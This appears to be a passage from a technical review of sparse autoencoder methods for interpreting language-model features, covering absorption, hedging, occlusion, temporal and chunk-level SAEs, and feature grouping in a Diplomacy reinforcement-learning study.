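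When a feature absorbs another, its decoder direction combines several patterns, even though it activates on only one. Suppose an SAE's training text consists only of reasoning traces, and "wait" appears there only when the model is checking a step. The "wait" feature's decoder direction could then include checking, and a general checking feature could fail to activate on that word. Amplifying the "wait" feature might make the model check its work, even though the feature activates like a simple word detector. If someone reworded a passage to remove "wait", the general feature would start to activate and the "wait" feature would stop.

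Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *C²R* that splitting and absorption both occur because an SAE optimises each input separately, so nothing makes it assign a concept to the same feature every time. When they penalised features with similar directions for firing together, both problems decreased and reconstruction stayed as good. This suggests that the activations don't force an SAE to divide concepts so arbitrarily.

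### Hedging in small dictionaries

An SAE can also mix patterns when it doesn't have enough features to represent them all, even without a sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. They trained an SAE with one feature on two patterns. The first occurred in 25% of inputs, and the second occurred in 20% of those inputs and nowhere else. The feature mostly learned the first pattern but included the second at about a quarter of the strength.

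If the feature ignores the second pattern, the average squared error is 0.05, because that pattern is present in 5% of inputs. Tilting the feature slightly towards the second pattern makes the reconstruction a little worse when the first occurs alone, but better when both occur. The average error is lowest, at 0.038, when the feature includes the second pattern at 0.24 times the strength of the first.

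Correlation between two patterns is enough to cause hedging. If the second pattern tends to occur when the first is absent, the feature learns a negative amount of it. A stronger sparsity penalty can prevent hedging between weakly correlated patterns, but it didn't help when one pattern implied the other or when the two tended not to occur together. SAEs with enough features for both patterns learned them correctly even when they were correlated.

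To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old feature had been covering part of a new one's pattern, its decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but they found some at every size up to 65,536.

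In one case, a single feature added to an SAE with 8,192 features learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The existing feature that changed most in the new feature's direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link a style sheet. Before the addition, it had apparently substituted for the missing feature.

Hedging and absorption require different responses. Hedging mixes a small amount of a correlated pattern into a feature's encoder and decoder. In absorption, the general feature keeps its decoder direction but fails to fire on some inputs where it should. Hedging gets weaker in larger SAEs, while absorption gets stronger. So if a "reasoning" feature in a small SAE responds weakly to equations, which often accompany reasoning, and the matching feature in a larger SAE does not, hedging is the likely explanation.

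### Strong patterns that hide weak ones

An SAE learns features mainly for strong, common patterns, because representing these reduces its loss most. In the merging example, a pattern of strength 1 adds 1 to the loss if the SAE ignores it and 0.19 if the SAE has a feature for it, a reduction of 0.81. For a pattern of strength 0.3, the reduction is only 0.04, so the weaker pattern would have to appear about 20 times as often to reduce the loss by the same amount.

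This effect is called occlusion. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) observed that SAEs tend to learn stronger patterns over weaker ones, and reproduced this tendency in toy models. If a model represents a behaviour such as checking a step more weakly than the word it has just read, such as "wait", the SAE could learn a good feature for the word and none for the behaviour, even though the model relies on both.

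Labelled examples can reveal a pattern that an SAE has missed. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They labelled each sentence with three attributes: the name that should come next, the name that appears twice, and which of these two names comes first. For each value of an attribute, such as "Mary" as the next name, they averaged the activations over the sentences with that value and subtracted the average over all sentences. This gave them one direction per value, and they could approximate any activation by adding the overall average and the directions for that sentence's three values.

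They tested these supervised features by intervening on the model. Replacing the activations with their approximations largely preserved the model's performance, while removing the approximated part disrupted it. They could also edit what the model had stored about the sentence by swapping one name's direction for another's. They then used these directions as a benchmark for SAEs.

SAEs trained on the task sentences and SAEs trained on general web text both contained interpretable features for the task. Some task-trained SAEs, particularly the Gated and TopK types, worked about as well as the supervised features for editing the attributes. An SAE can therefore separate attributes well under favourable conditions. However, the comparison requires researchers to know the relevant attributes in advance. Makelov and colleagues found that the choice of attributes mattered a lot, and there is no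 agreed list of attributes for reasoning.

If occlusion explains why a reasoning feature is missing, it should be possible to use labelled passages to find a direction that detects checking even when the word "wait" is absent. Adding or removing this direction should affect the model, and no single SAE feature would match it.

### One direction divided by context

A feature that covers only part of one pattern can also appear to bundle several. This happens in the feature sharding that Zhang and Wang describe, where features share a direction but fire in different contexts. For example, an SAE might have one feature for colour in passages with gendered language and another for colour in a particular grammatical position. Each would seem to combine colour with something unrelated, although both write the same colour direction.

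One example is a pair of features in an SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on Pythia-160M. One fires on "the", and the other fires on possessives such as "whose" and the ending "'s". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, compared with 0.21 for their encoder directions. In the test text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times.

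To compare the effects of these two features, Zhang and Wang added their decoder directions, scaled to the same length, in 18 prompts where neither feature fired naturally. Both usually made the word "aim" more likely, raising its logit (its score before conversion to a probability) by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. The two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94. This isn't very surprising, since similar directions should have similar effects, but it indicates that the remaining difference between the directions hardly mattered here. The pair also raised the word's logit by 0.47 more, on average, than control pairs with less similar decoder directions.

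Among pairs of features with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired in largely separate places, as sharding requires. In another 15.3%, one feature fired mostly in places where the other also fired, which is consistent with absorption. An SAE can have both sharding and absorption.

Sharding complicates paraphrase tests. If a "reasoning" feature stops activating when someone rewords a passage, another feature with a similar decoder direction may have activated instead. The model's representation of the reasoning could then be stable even though each feature depends on wording. Researchers can check for this by comparing the original feature's decoder direction with those of the other features that become active on the paraphrase.

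### Concepts that form curves

All the mechanisms so far are based on the assumption that a concept is a direction, which can be stronger or weaker. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* looks at concepts that vary continuously. It examines activations in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for sentences that differ only in an age, a temperature, a day of the week or a colour. The values of each concept lay along a smooth curve or surface, known as a manifold. The days of the week formed a loop. Moving activations gradually from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday also changed the model's predictions gradually.

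An SAE can represent a curve in two simple ways. In *capture*, a small group of features fires for every point on the curve, and their relative strengths give the point's position. In *tiling*, each feature covers one stretch of the curve. Trained SAEs tend to mix the two, which the paper calls *dilution*. Many overlapping features fire, some for narrow ranges of the curve and others for wide ones.

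The paper tested this on artificial data made from known curves and surfaces in 128 dimensions, using SAEs with 512 features. SAEs with about four active features per input captured the curves and surfaces best. When many more features were active, redundant ones fired together, while SAEs with fewer active features used the same features for unrelated curves, which leads directly to bundling.

Even a feature that covers one curve can look bundled when someone examines it alone. Suppose a model represents confidence as a curve from doubt to certainty. A feature for one stretch of that curve might fire on "wait", on a cautious weather forecast and on a polite refusal. Someone reading these examples might see three unrelated patterns or label the feature "weather forecasts".

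If this explanation is right, related features should fire on neighbouring ranges of the concept, and SAEs trained from different random starting points should divide the curve in different places. Steering the model by amplifying one feature should also work poorly, because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. Researchers had already observed that features vary between training runs and that steering is unreliable, so these observations fit the explanation but don't test it independently.

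### Is the bundle in the SAE or in the model?

The model itself may represent content and form together, because predicting the next word requires learning both a thought and how people usually phrase it. "Wait" helps predict that a check will follow, and finding a mistake helps predict "wait". Bricken and colleagues also showed, in a calculation with a single neuron, that training can favour units that mix patterns. If the model does combine the patterns, a bundled feature describes it accurately, and splitting that feature would misrepresent what the model has learned.

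Holism about meaning, the theory that expressions get their meaning from their relations to other expressions, lends this view some philosophical support. Grindrod argues that language models fit holism because they place words in a space where closeness reflects similarity of meaning. SAE features seem to favour a rival theory, in which the meaning of "king" is made up of parts such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". He concludes that holism survives this challenge, provided the features are countable.

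His argument is about the meanings of words and may not apply to behaviour. If it does, the role of "wait" in reasoning may be part of how the model represents the word, with no separate core meaning to extract. But this would not easily explain why a feature also fires on "wait" in a note about a bus. The activation for a word depends on the text before it, so a model that represented words through their relations could still distinguish the two uses.

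Peng and colleagues argue the opposite, that representations are built from atomic features. They assume that some set of directions can describe every activation exactly, using at most K at a time. They prove that, if the inputs are varied enough, no other set can do this with fewer directions per input. A set with fewer directions overall would sometimes need at least twice as many per input. They also prove that larger SAEs should recover more of the atomic features, starting with the most common, if the sparsity setting suits the data.

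They tested the theory on two text-embedding models, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features:

- About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had matches in all five larger sizes.
- SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, depending on the pair. For principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, the overlap was usually zero and never above 15%.
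- For word prefixes, places and species, the largest two SAEs were best at recovering both general and specific concepts. Some general concepts disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones.

The last result seems to conflict with Chanin and colleagues' finding that larger SAEs have more absorption. The two studies used different kinds of model, and Peng and colleagues' theory applies only when the SAE allows a suitable number of active features. It is not yet known whether general features also return in large SAEs trained on the token activations of models that generate text.

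A feature that appears in many SAEs is less likely to be an accident of one dictionary. But a bundle can also persist if its patterns occur together in all the texts the SAEs were trained on. A more informative test would be to train SAEs on collections of text that differ in how often "wait" accompanies reasoning. As the two appear apart more often, the bundle should weaken if it came from the training text but remain if it came from the model.

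The supervised method suggests a more direct test, which doesn't need an SAE. Researchers would write four sets of matched passages: reasoning with "wait", reasoning without it, "wait" without reasoning, and neither. They would record the activation at the same later token in each, such as the full stop that ends the sentence, and average it within each set. The quantity of interest is the interaction:

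I = m(both) − m(reasoning only) − m("wait" only) + m(neither)

If the model adds a part for reasoning and a part for "wait", the interaction is close to zero. If the two parts also point in clearly different directions, the model represents the patterns separately, and the bundle comes from the SAE. If they point in nearly the same direction, the model uses one direction for both patterns, and the bundled feature is accurate. A large interaction would mean that the model represents something specific to the combination. Shuffling the passages among the four sets would show how large an interaction can arise by chance.

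Averages can reveal information in the activations that the model may not use. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained small models on artificial languages with fully known rules. One language consisted of arithmetic expressions, and an SAE feature fired exactly when one more expression was needed to complete the sequence. But setting this feature to zero or to its extreme values didn't change how many expressions the model wrote. Changing a feature for adjectives in a simple version of English also had almost no effect. Both features matched real variables in the languages, but the models apparently didn't depend on those directions.

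Researchers therefore also need to intervene on the bundle and its parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines whether amplifying a feature has comparable effects in different contexts. For the bundled feature, these could be a proof and a note about a bus. If amplifying the feature has the same effect in both, and amplifying each of its two parts separately also has that effect, the model probably treats the bundle as one thing. If the "wait" part only makes the word "wait" more likely and the reasoning part only leads to checking, the model treats them as two. Ma and colleagues measured how SAE features respond to altered passages, not how the underlying activations divide, so their results are compatible with either explanation.

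## Training autoencoders to separate meaning from wording

Merging and absorption both result partly from how researchers train an SAE, so changing the training might reduce them. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that standard training ignores the order of language because it reconstructs each token's activation separately from its neighbours'. In "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy", the topic stays the same while the grammar changes from word to word. A feature for plant biology should therefore stay active across the sentence, and one for plural nouns should fire only on "plants". Standard training doesn't favour features that stay active over those that fire briefly. In one public SAE, Bhalla and colleagues found more than 50 features for the word "the".

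### Matryoshka training

Temporal SAEs build on an earlier remedy, Matryoshka training, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. The smallest dictionary must reconstruct the activation on its own, and each larger one adds features that reduce the remaining error. For example, *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) uses an SAE with five nested dictionaries, ranging from general to increasingly specific features.

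This makes absorption less likely. If the smallest dictionary has a general feature for words that start with S but no specific feature for "short", the general feature has to activate on "short" too. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, on a standard set of tests with Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than other types of SAE and reconstructed activations about as well. It also reports that they take more compute to train and don't reliably learn the same features from one run to the next.

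General features aren't necessarily about meaning, however. Commas are more common than any topic, so the smallest dictionary may well include a comma detector. Bhalla and colleagues found that the first part of their own Matryoshka SAE held most of the SAE's information about both grammar and topic.

### The temporal loss

A Temporal SAE has two nested sets. The first 20% of its features are "high-level" and the other 80% are "low-level". Training minimises

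‖x − x̂ₕ‖² + ‖x − x̂‖² + αC

Here x̂ₕ is the reconstruction from the high-level features alone, and x̂ is the reconstruction from all the features. The first two terms come from ordinary Matryoshka training. Bhalla and colleagues add the term C and set its weight, α, to 1.

To calculate C, they take N pairs of adjacent tokens from different texts. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between the high-level features of the later token in pair i and those of the earlier token in pair j. Each pair contributes

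−ln[exp(sᵢᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))]

where the sum in the denominator runs over all N pairs. C is the average of these contributions, plus the same quantity with the earlier and later tokens swapped. It is low when a token resembles its own neighbour more than it resembles tokens from other texts.

In a batch of two pairs, each contribution to the loss is 0.31 if neighbouring tokens match perfectly and the two texts share no high-level features. It rises to 0.69 if the high-level features are identical everywhere, or if no two tokens have any in common. A high-level feature that never changes therefore does no more to lower the loss than one that changes at every word. The low-level features have no such constraint, so they can represent whatever varies quickly.

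This loss rewards anything that stays constant between neighbouring tokens and differs between texts. It has no term specific to meaning, so it rewards the language, genre and layout as well as the topic.

### What Temporal SAEs recover

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs with about 16,000 features on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. They ran exam questions through each model and trained probes on the features of each question's last 20 tokens to predict the question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than the other two on subject and question, and about as well on part of speech.

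Further experiments on Pythia show what the contrast between texts contributes. The changes below are in probe accuracy, using five features.

| Change to the training | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only penalise differences between neighbours, with no contrast to other texts | −7 points | −10 points | +1 point |
| Pair each token with a random earlier one, instead of its neighbour | −2 points | +11 points | −10 points |

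Pairing tokens over longer distances made it much easier to recognise the individual question but no easier to recognise its subject. Features that last longer evidently aren't necessarily more abstract, and may instead capture whatever makes one passage distinctive.

The high-level features hold more of the information about subject and passage than the other set does, but the two sets hold equal amounts of information about parts of speech. A high-level feature can therefore still depend on wording.

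Temporal SAEs reconstruct activations almost as well as the two alternatives. They explained 94% of the variance in Pythia's activations, compared with 95% for both alternatives, and 75% in Gemma's, compared with 75% and 76%. Their description scores were slightly lower on Pythia (0.81, compared with 0.83 and 0.85) and equal on Gemma. Training them also takes more memory, because every token is paired with its neighbour.

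When Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated passages, most of the strongest Temporal features switched at the boundaries, but a few kept firing into the next passage. The researchers suggest that the model itself retains the earlier context. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds something similar in ordinary SAEs, where a feature's direction remains detectable in the activations after the tokens that made it fire. If the direction for "wait" persists in this way, a feature could respond to it for several tokens and look like a feature for reasoning.

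Smooth features are convenient for following a behaviour that spans many tokens, so *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* uses a Temporal SAE to study reasoning.

### A length difference in safety data

Bhalla and colleagues used a Temporal SAE to examine a dataset that Anthropic built to train models to be helpful and harmless. Each entry pairs a response that a human rater chose with one that the rater rejected. The researchers averaged each feature's activity over each response and looked for features that were more active in the rejected responses.

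Some features were expected, such as those for crime and violent behaviour. Others seemed irrelevant, including "legal and formal language", "quotes and speech" and "transition words and phrases". These correlated with response length. In the first 1,000 pairs, rejected responses averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38. Raters often had to choose between a harmful answer and a useless one, and they preferred the useless one. It was often a single irrelevant sentence, while the harmful answer complied at length and included quotations. A model trained on these choices could learn to avoid long or formal answers as well as harmful ones.

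A Matryoshka SAE picked out features that were harder to connect to the data, such as one for bicycle components. But the Temporal SAE's list had problems too. Its feature with the largest difference was labelled "varied text concepts", and its top 15 included "the word the" and "phone numbers". The method revealed a flaw in the dataset, but the researchers had to read the responses and measure their lengths to understand it. They might have concluded from the labels alone that raters dislike formal language.

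### Averaging over a turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, change only the SAE's input. They average the model's activations over one turn of a conversation, which is everything the user or the assistant writes before the other replies, and train the SAE to reconstruct that average.

Averaging weakens patterns that occur on only a few tokens. Suppose a 300-token answer contains "wait" three times, each with a strength of 1, and has a cautious tone with a strength of 0.3 on every token. The word is the stronger pattern on those three tokens, but its average strength over the whole answer is 0.01, while the tone's is still 0.3. Averaging therefore counteracts occlusion, in which an SAE learns strong patterns and misses weak ones. It doesn't remove wording that runs through the whole answer, such as a habit of writing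 in bullet points.

Der and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SAEs of 32,768 features. Their baseline was an ordinary per-token SAE, using either the sum or the maximum of each feature's activity over the turn. A language model summarised each of 2,000 turns in 24 fields, such as topic, tone and intent. A judge model then decided which SAE's feature descriptions covered the summary more completely. Turn-averaged features beat the per-token maximum in 79.7% of comparisons.

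Turn-averaged features did worse when the judge had to pick the right text from ten candidates, with an accuracy of 73.9% compared with 95.0% for the per-token maximum. Averaging removes details that often identify a text. Turn-averaged features also can't reconstruct individual tokens. Their reconstruction error was 1.80, compared with 0.16 for the per-token SAE and 1 for a reconstruction of all zeros.

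The gain in coverage is less certain than the 79.7% figure suggests. Der and colleagues tried two judge models with two prompt formats, and the average win rate for turn-averaged features ranged from 49% to 83%. They consider the judge that produced the 49% unreliable. The describing model was also given whole turns for one SAE and marked tokens for the other, so some of the advantage could come from the descriptions. When descriptions were compared with summary fields numerically, without a judge, turn-averaged features still scored higher than the per-token sum, but only slightly (0.663 to 0.647).

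An example from Der and colleagues shows how a turn-averaged feature can bundle a type of puzzle with wrong answers to it. In a public collection of chatbot conversations, one chatbot wrote that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. When Qwen processed this sentence, the active turn-averaged features included "incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the per-token SAE had active features only for digits and numerical reasoning. They conclude that the turn-averaged features identify the error. But if the chatbots in the collection usually get these puzzles wrong, a feature for the puzzle alone would have the same top examples. Giving Qwen the same sentence with the correct answer, 88, would help show whether the feature responds to the error or only to the puzzle.

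A nested version is trained to reconstruct both the average, using half of its features, and each token, using all of them. Its per-token error was 0.167, almost as low as the ordinary SAE's, but the judge ranked its descriptions lowest for coverage.

### Working on chunks

A conversational turn can contain several behaviours, and ordinary documents have no turns. Wang and colleagues therefore train on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They used a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and SAEs with 65,536 features, with BatchTopK and Temporal SAEs as baselines. Their three versions differ in what the SAE must predict from a chunk's average activation:

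- *Mean-Chunk* reconstructs that same average.
- *Cross-Chunk* predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which the model has processed separately.
- *Joint-Chunk* does both, using part of its dictionary for the neighbour.

Cross-Chunk training favours features that ignore wording found in only one of the two chunks. One test used SAE features to find a passage's neighbour among 749 candidates when the two passages shared few words. The correct passage ranked in the top five 77.0% of the time with Cross-Chunk features and 64.1% with Temporal SAE features. But neighbouring chunks also share a genre, an author and often a layout, so features for these help with the prediction too.

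Like turn averaging, Mean-Chunk mainly loses detail, so it can't show where in a chunk the model changed its conclusion. It retained 93.8% of the variance in the chunk averages, but this figure doesn't measure how well it represents any single token. The Temporal SAE was also better than Mean-Chunk at detecting reasoning in passages that researchers hadn't reworded.

### Does a surface rule explain the feature?

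Wang and colleagues measured directly how many features respond to more than wording. They picked 1,000 features at random from each SAE, including any that were hard to interpret. For each one, a judge model read ten passages that strongly activated it, all from different documents. The judge didn't know which SAE the feature came from or how strongly it had fired. It assigned one of three levels:

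| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | No reusable rule covers at least six of the ten passages |
| 1 | One surface rule alone explains at least eight |
| 2 | One coherent concept is the best explanation for at least six |

Surface rules include exact words, fixed phrases, names, punctuation, local grammar and boilerplate. A feature counts as high-level only if it reaches level 2 and no single surface rule can explain the pattern. A reasoning feature whose passages all contain "wait" would therefore fail, even if they all contain reasoning.

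By this measure, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features were high-level, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK and 16.8% for the Temporal SAE. The sampling error is about three percentage points, so Mean-Chunk's advantage is clear. The Temporal SAE result is harder to interpret because only a fifth of its features have the temporal constraint, and a sample of the whole dictionary might not show an improvement among them.

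The test is good at catching pure word detectors but can miss bundled features. Suppose six of the ten passages contain reasoning without "wait", and the other four are about waiting for buses. The concept explains six passages and the surface rule only four, so the feature passes. Because the judge reads only strong activations, it can also miss a surface pattern that activates the feature weakly. A simple improvement would be to ask the judge to explain the passages that don't match the concept.

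### Penalising features made from other features

The methods so far change how much text a feature covers. Levinson's *MetaSAEs* (2026) instead works on single tokens and tries to stop one feature from combining several concepts. It builds on a 2024 experiment by Bussmann and colleagues, who trained a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "German" and "famous person".

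Levinson trains the two SAEs together. The small one learns to rebuild the main SAE's decoder directions from a few shared parts. The main SAE then pays a penalty for each direction d that is easy to rebuild:

p = exp(−‖d − d̂‖² / σ²)

where d̂ is the small SAE's version of d and σ² sets how quickly the penalty fades. A perfect copy gives a penalty of 1. If σ² is 1 and d has a length of 1, a direction that the small SAE can't rebuild at all gives 0.37.

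In the merging example, the small SAE could easily rebuild a feature halfway between "wait" and checking a step if it had learned both parts. But it has only 1,800 features for 20,480 directions, so it mostly learns parts that many directions share. If no other feature uses those two parts, the merged direction could go unpenalised.

On GPT-2 Large, adding the penalty made the features' firing patterns 7.5% less correlated than in the same SAE without it, but a stronger penalty made them more correlated. The average fuzzing score, which ranges from −1 to 1, rose from 0.230 to 0.248, though only 51.6% of matched features improved. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's output raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% without the penalty.

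Levinson also looked for features that the penalty had split. In GPT-2, one feature for "let" became three: one for making suggestions ("Let's go"), one for introducing a new point ("Let me now turn to") and one for giving permission. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature for "cookies" became one for baking and two for the files that websites store in a browser. The results for Gemma are preliminary because Levinson hadn't finished training those SAEs.

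These new features distinguish uses of a word, which is useful if "wait" sometimes introduces a check and sometimes means waiting for a bus. But they all still depend on the word, so the penalty can't produce a feature for checking that activates when "wait" is absent. The two web features for "cookies" suggest that the penalty can also split a concept unnecessarily.

### Replacing directions with subspaces

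Some concepts may not fit a single direction. Suppose a concept can take any position on a circle, and only one ordinary feature can fire for it at a time. To keep the error below a tenth of the circle's radius, each feature can cover an arc of about 11.5 degrees, so the SAE needs 32 of them. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of features. Two coordinates that can be positive or negative would describe every point on the circle exactly.

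Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, generalise this argument. If a concept occupies d dimensions and only k features may fire for it, with k smaller than d, the number of features needed grows at least in proportion to

(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the size of the activation and ε is the permitted error. They also prove that an L1 penalty favours extra directions even when the SAE already has enough to describe the concept. The merging example showed this on a small scale, where a third feature lowered the loss.

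One solution is to make a group of directions the basic unit. The SAE selects which groups are active, and the coordinates within an active group can vary freely. A further penalty lets a group use fewer dimensions if its concept is simple. The GPT-2 Small experiment used 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 active at a time, and compared this SAE with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs of the same total size.

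| Measure | Subspace SAE | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter features fully absorbed | 8.7% | 21.4% (BatchTopK) |
| Average absorption for families such as months and colours | 23.9% | 46.4% (Matryoshka) |
| Identifying the family member, such as which month | 86.2% | 68.9% (BatchTopK) |
| Description score | 83.2% | 88.4% (Matryoshka) |
| Model performance retained | 98.7% | 99.7% (BatchTopK) |

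The last row shows that replacing the activations reduces the model's performance about four times as much as with BatchTopK. The lower description score is unsurprising, because a single description has to cover everything a group represents. One group, for example, responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied different regions within it.

Those four are closely related, but a group could also represent reasoning in one region and "wait" in another. You couldn't tell from its total activity which was present, so describing a group also requires looking at its coordinates. Dalili and Mahdavi note that learning a subspace doesn't make the coordinates inside it interpretable.

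### Matching the method to the behaviour

No study compares all these methods on the same model and behaviour. The following suggestions are based on what each one preserves:

| What to describe | Suitable method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The tone, persona or purpose of a whole answer | Turn-averaged SAE | Whether the feature follows the topic or format |
| Planning or backtracking over several sentences | Mean-Chunk SAE | Whether it fires on similar passages without that behaviour |
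| A change partway through a text | Temporal SAE | Whether activity carries over from earlier text |
| Different uses of the same word | MetaSAE | Whether the behaviour also occurs without the word |
| A concept with many related values, such as dates | Subspace SAE | Which region of the group is active |
| A stock phrase or punctuation habit | Ordinary per-token SAE | Whether the label claims more than the phrase |

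Topic and genre are especially hard to separate when features cover more text. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a whole-sentence feature labelled "Music Critical Reception". Its examples all come from Wikipedia and describe a song or track as receiving some kind of "reviews from music critics". The feature could respond to music, reviews, an encyclopaedic style or that phrase. Testing the feature on angry fan posts about a song and encyclopaedia entries about a film's reviews would help separate these possibilities. A feature for a model's reasoning could similarly bundle reasoning with mathematics or with the layout of a worked solution.

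### Tests with rewritten passages

Most of the candidate reasoning features that Ma and colleagues took from ordinary SAEs responded to token injection. The papers on turn-averaged SAEs, MetaSAEs and subspace SAEs report no comparable test, nor any test of whether a feature still fires after a passage is reworded. The closest test is on Wang and colleagues' set of rewritten passages, where a Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the backtracking that contained no cue words.

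A Temporal SAE had the lowest overall score in the same test. Its features fired more often on passages without reasoning than on reworded passages with reasoning, by about 48 percentage points. For BatchTopK, the difference was about 7 points in the same direction.

The design of the passages explains at least part of this. The passages without reasoning contained the words that most strongly activate the token-level features, and kept the original topic, people and setting. The reworded reasoning passages kept the broad topic but introduced new people and details. A smooth feature that follows what a passage is about would therefore tend to fire on the passages without reasoning. This puts Temporal SAEs at a disadvantage in the test, but it also suggests that persistence across tokens is a poor substitute for recognising reasoning.

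Token injection would be too easy a test for a feature that averages over a passage, because the few tokens that Ma and colleagues inserted would barely change the average. A fairer test would add whole sentences of stock phrases until they make up as large a share of the passage as they do in real reasoning traces.

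## Grouping features to describe what training changes

Researchers can also keep an existing SAE and combine its features into feature groups, reading each group as one pattern. Grouping can restore a concept that the SAE split, but it can also join patterns that the SAE had kept apart. Two studies from 2026 use groups to describe what training changes in a model. One, the Diplomacy study, groups features with similar descriptions, and the other, a study of preference data, groups features that fire on the same texts.

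### Tracking a model as it learns Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe and negotiate between moves. Yan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to play as France. Over many games, training made the choices that led to higher rewards more likely. Most of the reward came from gaining supply centres, the territories that decide the game, but the model also earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during the movement phases.

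The model improved in only one of two training runs of 3,200 games each. The main analysis covers 900 games from the successful run, 36 from each of its 25 batches. Yan and colleagues ran these games through Gemma 3 27B and an SAE with about 262,000 features, counting only activity on text that the trained model had written. They looked for features whose activity rose or fell as training went on.

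They summarised each feature's activity over a game in four ways: whether it fired, its maximum, its mean and its sum. The sum, combined with a rank correlation, gave the highest share of useful results. But the model earned points for sending messages, so it may have written more as training went on, which would raise the sums for many features even if the content of the messages stayed the same. This could partly explain why about 60% of features rose with training.

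### Grouping by description

A language model described each candidate feature and rated how interesting it was from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 meant "just formatting/punctuation" and 2 meant generic language patterns. Yan and colleagues discarded features rated below 3. They then gave the remaining descriptions to a language model, which sorted the features into themes and described each theme, quoting typical words. The model had to keep features that rose during training separate from those that fell.

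One group contains four features related to Napoleon and empire. They show the model increasingly writing as an emperor, with royal titles and grand rhetoric. The features for "empire" and royal titles both rose sharply at batch 13. Counts of related keywords rose along with the features, and so did the similarity between the messages and the feature descriptions, as measured by a separate text-embedding model. This is good evidence for the trend, partly because the behaviour here is the wording itself.

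Such evidence is harder to find when the wording only accompanies the behaviour. The grouping model's instructions include an example group called "Alliance-Building Language", which combines possessive pronouns such as "our" and "my", verbs such as "coordinate" and phrases such as "let's agree". But a player who writes "my armies will take your capital" also uses possessive pronouns, so the group could become more active as the model becomes more hostile. The grouping model reads only descriptions, so it can't check whether the features fire on the same messages.

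### Judges, developers and volunteers

Yan and colleagues compared their feature groups with single features and with hypotheses from a language-model summariser. Gemini 2.5 Flash shortened each game from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000 and then summarised each batch of games. Claude Opus 4.5 read these summaries and proposed ways the model's play had changed.

Three language models served as judges to test the hypotheses. Each judge received two 250-token excerpts, one from the first five batches and one from the last five, and had to pick the later one, once without a hypothesis and once with one. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

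Three developers of the training environment also rated whether each hypothesis was helpful and whether they could apply it clearly to new examples. They didn't know which method had produced each one. In a separate study, 32 volunteers did the same task as the language models.

| Source | Passed with language-model judges | Developers: helpful | Developers: clear | Improved volunteers' accuracy |
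|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature groups | 26 of 29 | 85% | 83% | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 | 63% | 72% | not tested |
| Summariser | 3 of 14 | 90% | 86% | 1 of 6 |

The groups' score of 26 out of 29 is weaker evidence than it looks because of how the researchers chose the excerpts. For a behaviour that is supposed to increase, the late excerpt came from a passage where one of the group's features had fired, while the early excerpt was random. If imperial language were equally common throughout training, the late excerpt would still contain it and the early one usually wouldn't. A judge who had read that imperial language increases would then correctly identify the late excerpt, and the false hypothesis would pass the test.

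The researchers also repeated the test with random excerpts from both periods. The average improvement stayed at 8.3 percentage points for the summariser and fell only from 8.0 to 7.0 for features. They don't give a separate figure for groups. The trends are probably real, since the researchers selected the features for their correlation with training. But the judges' results mainly show that the descriptions match the text on which the features fire.

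The three judges also agreed with one another far more often when they had a hypothesis. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the hypothesis gives the judges a real shared signal. But judges who all follow the same hint would agree more often even if the hint were wrong.

The comparison between the three sources is also uncertain. Yan and colleagues say they used 50 pairs per hypothesis, but one summariser hypothesis improved accuracy by 26.7 points with a p-value of 0.653. With 50 pairs, an improvement that large can't give a p-value much above 0.1, so either some hypotheses had far fewer pairs or the p-values include a correction that the paper doesn't mention. Either would make it harder for a hypothesis to pass.

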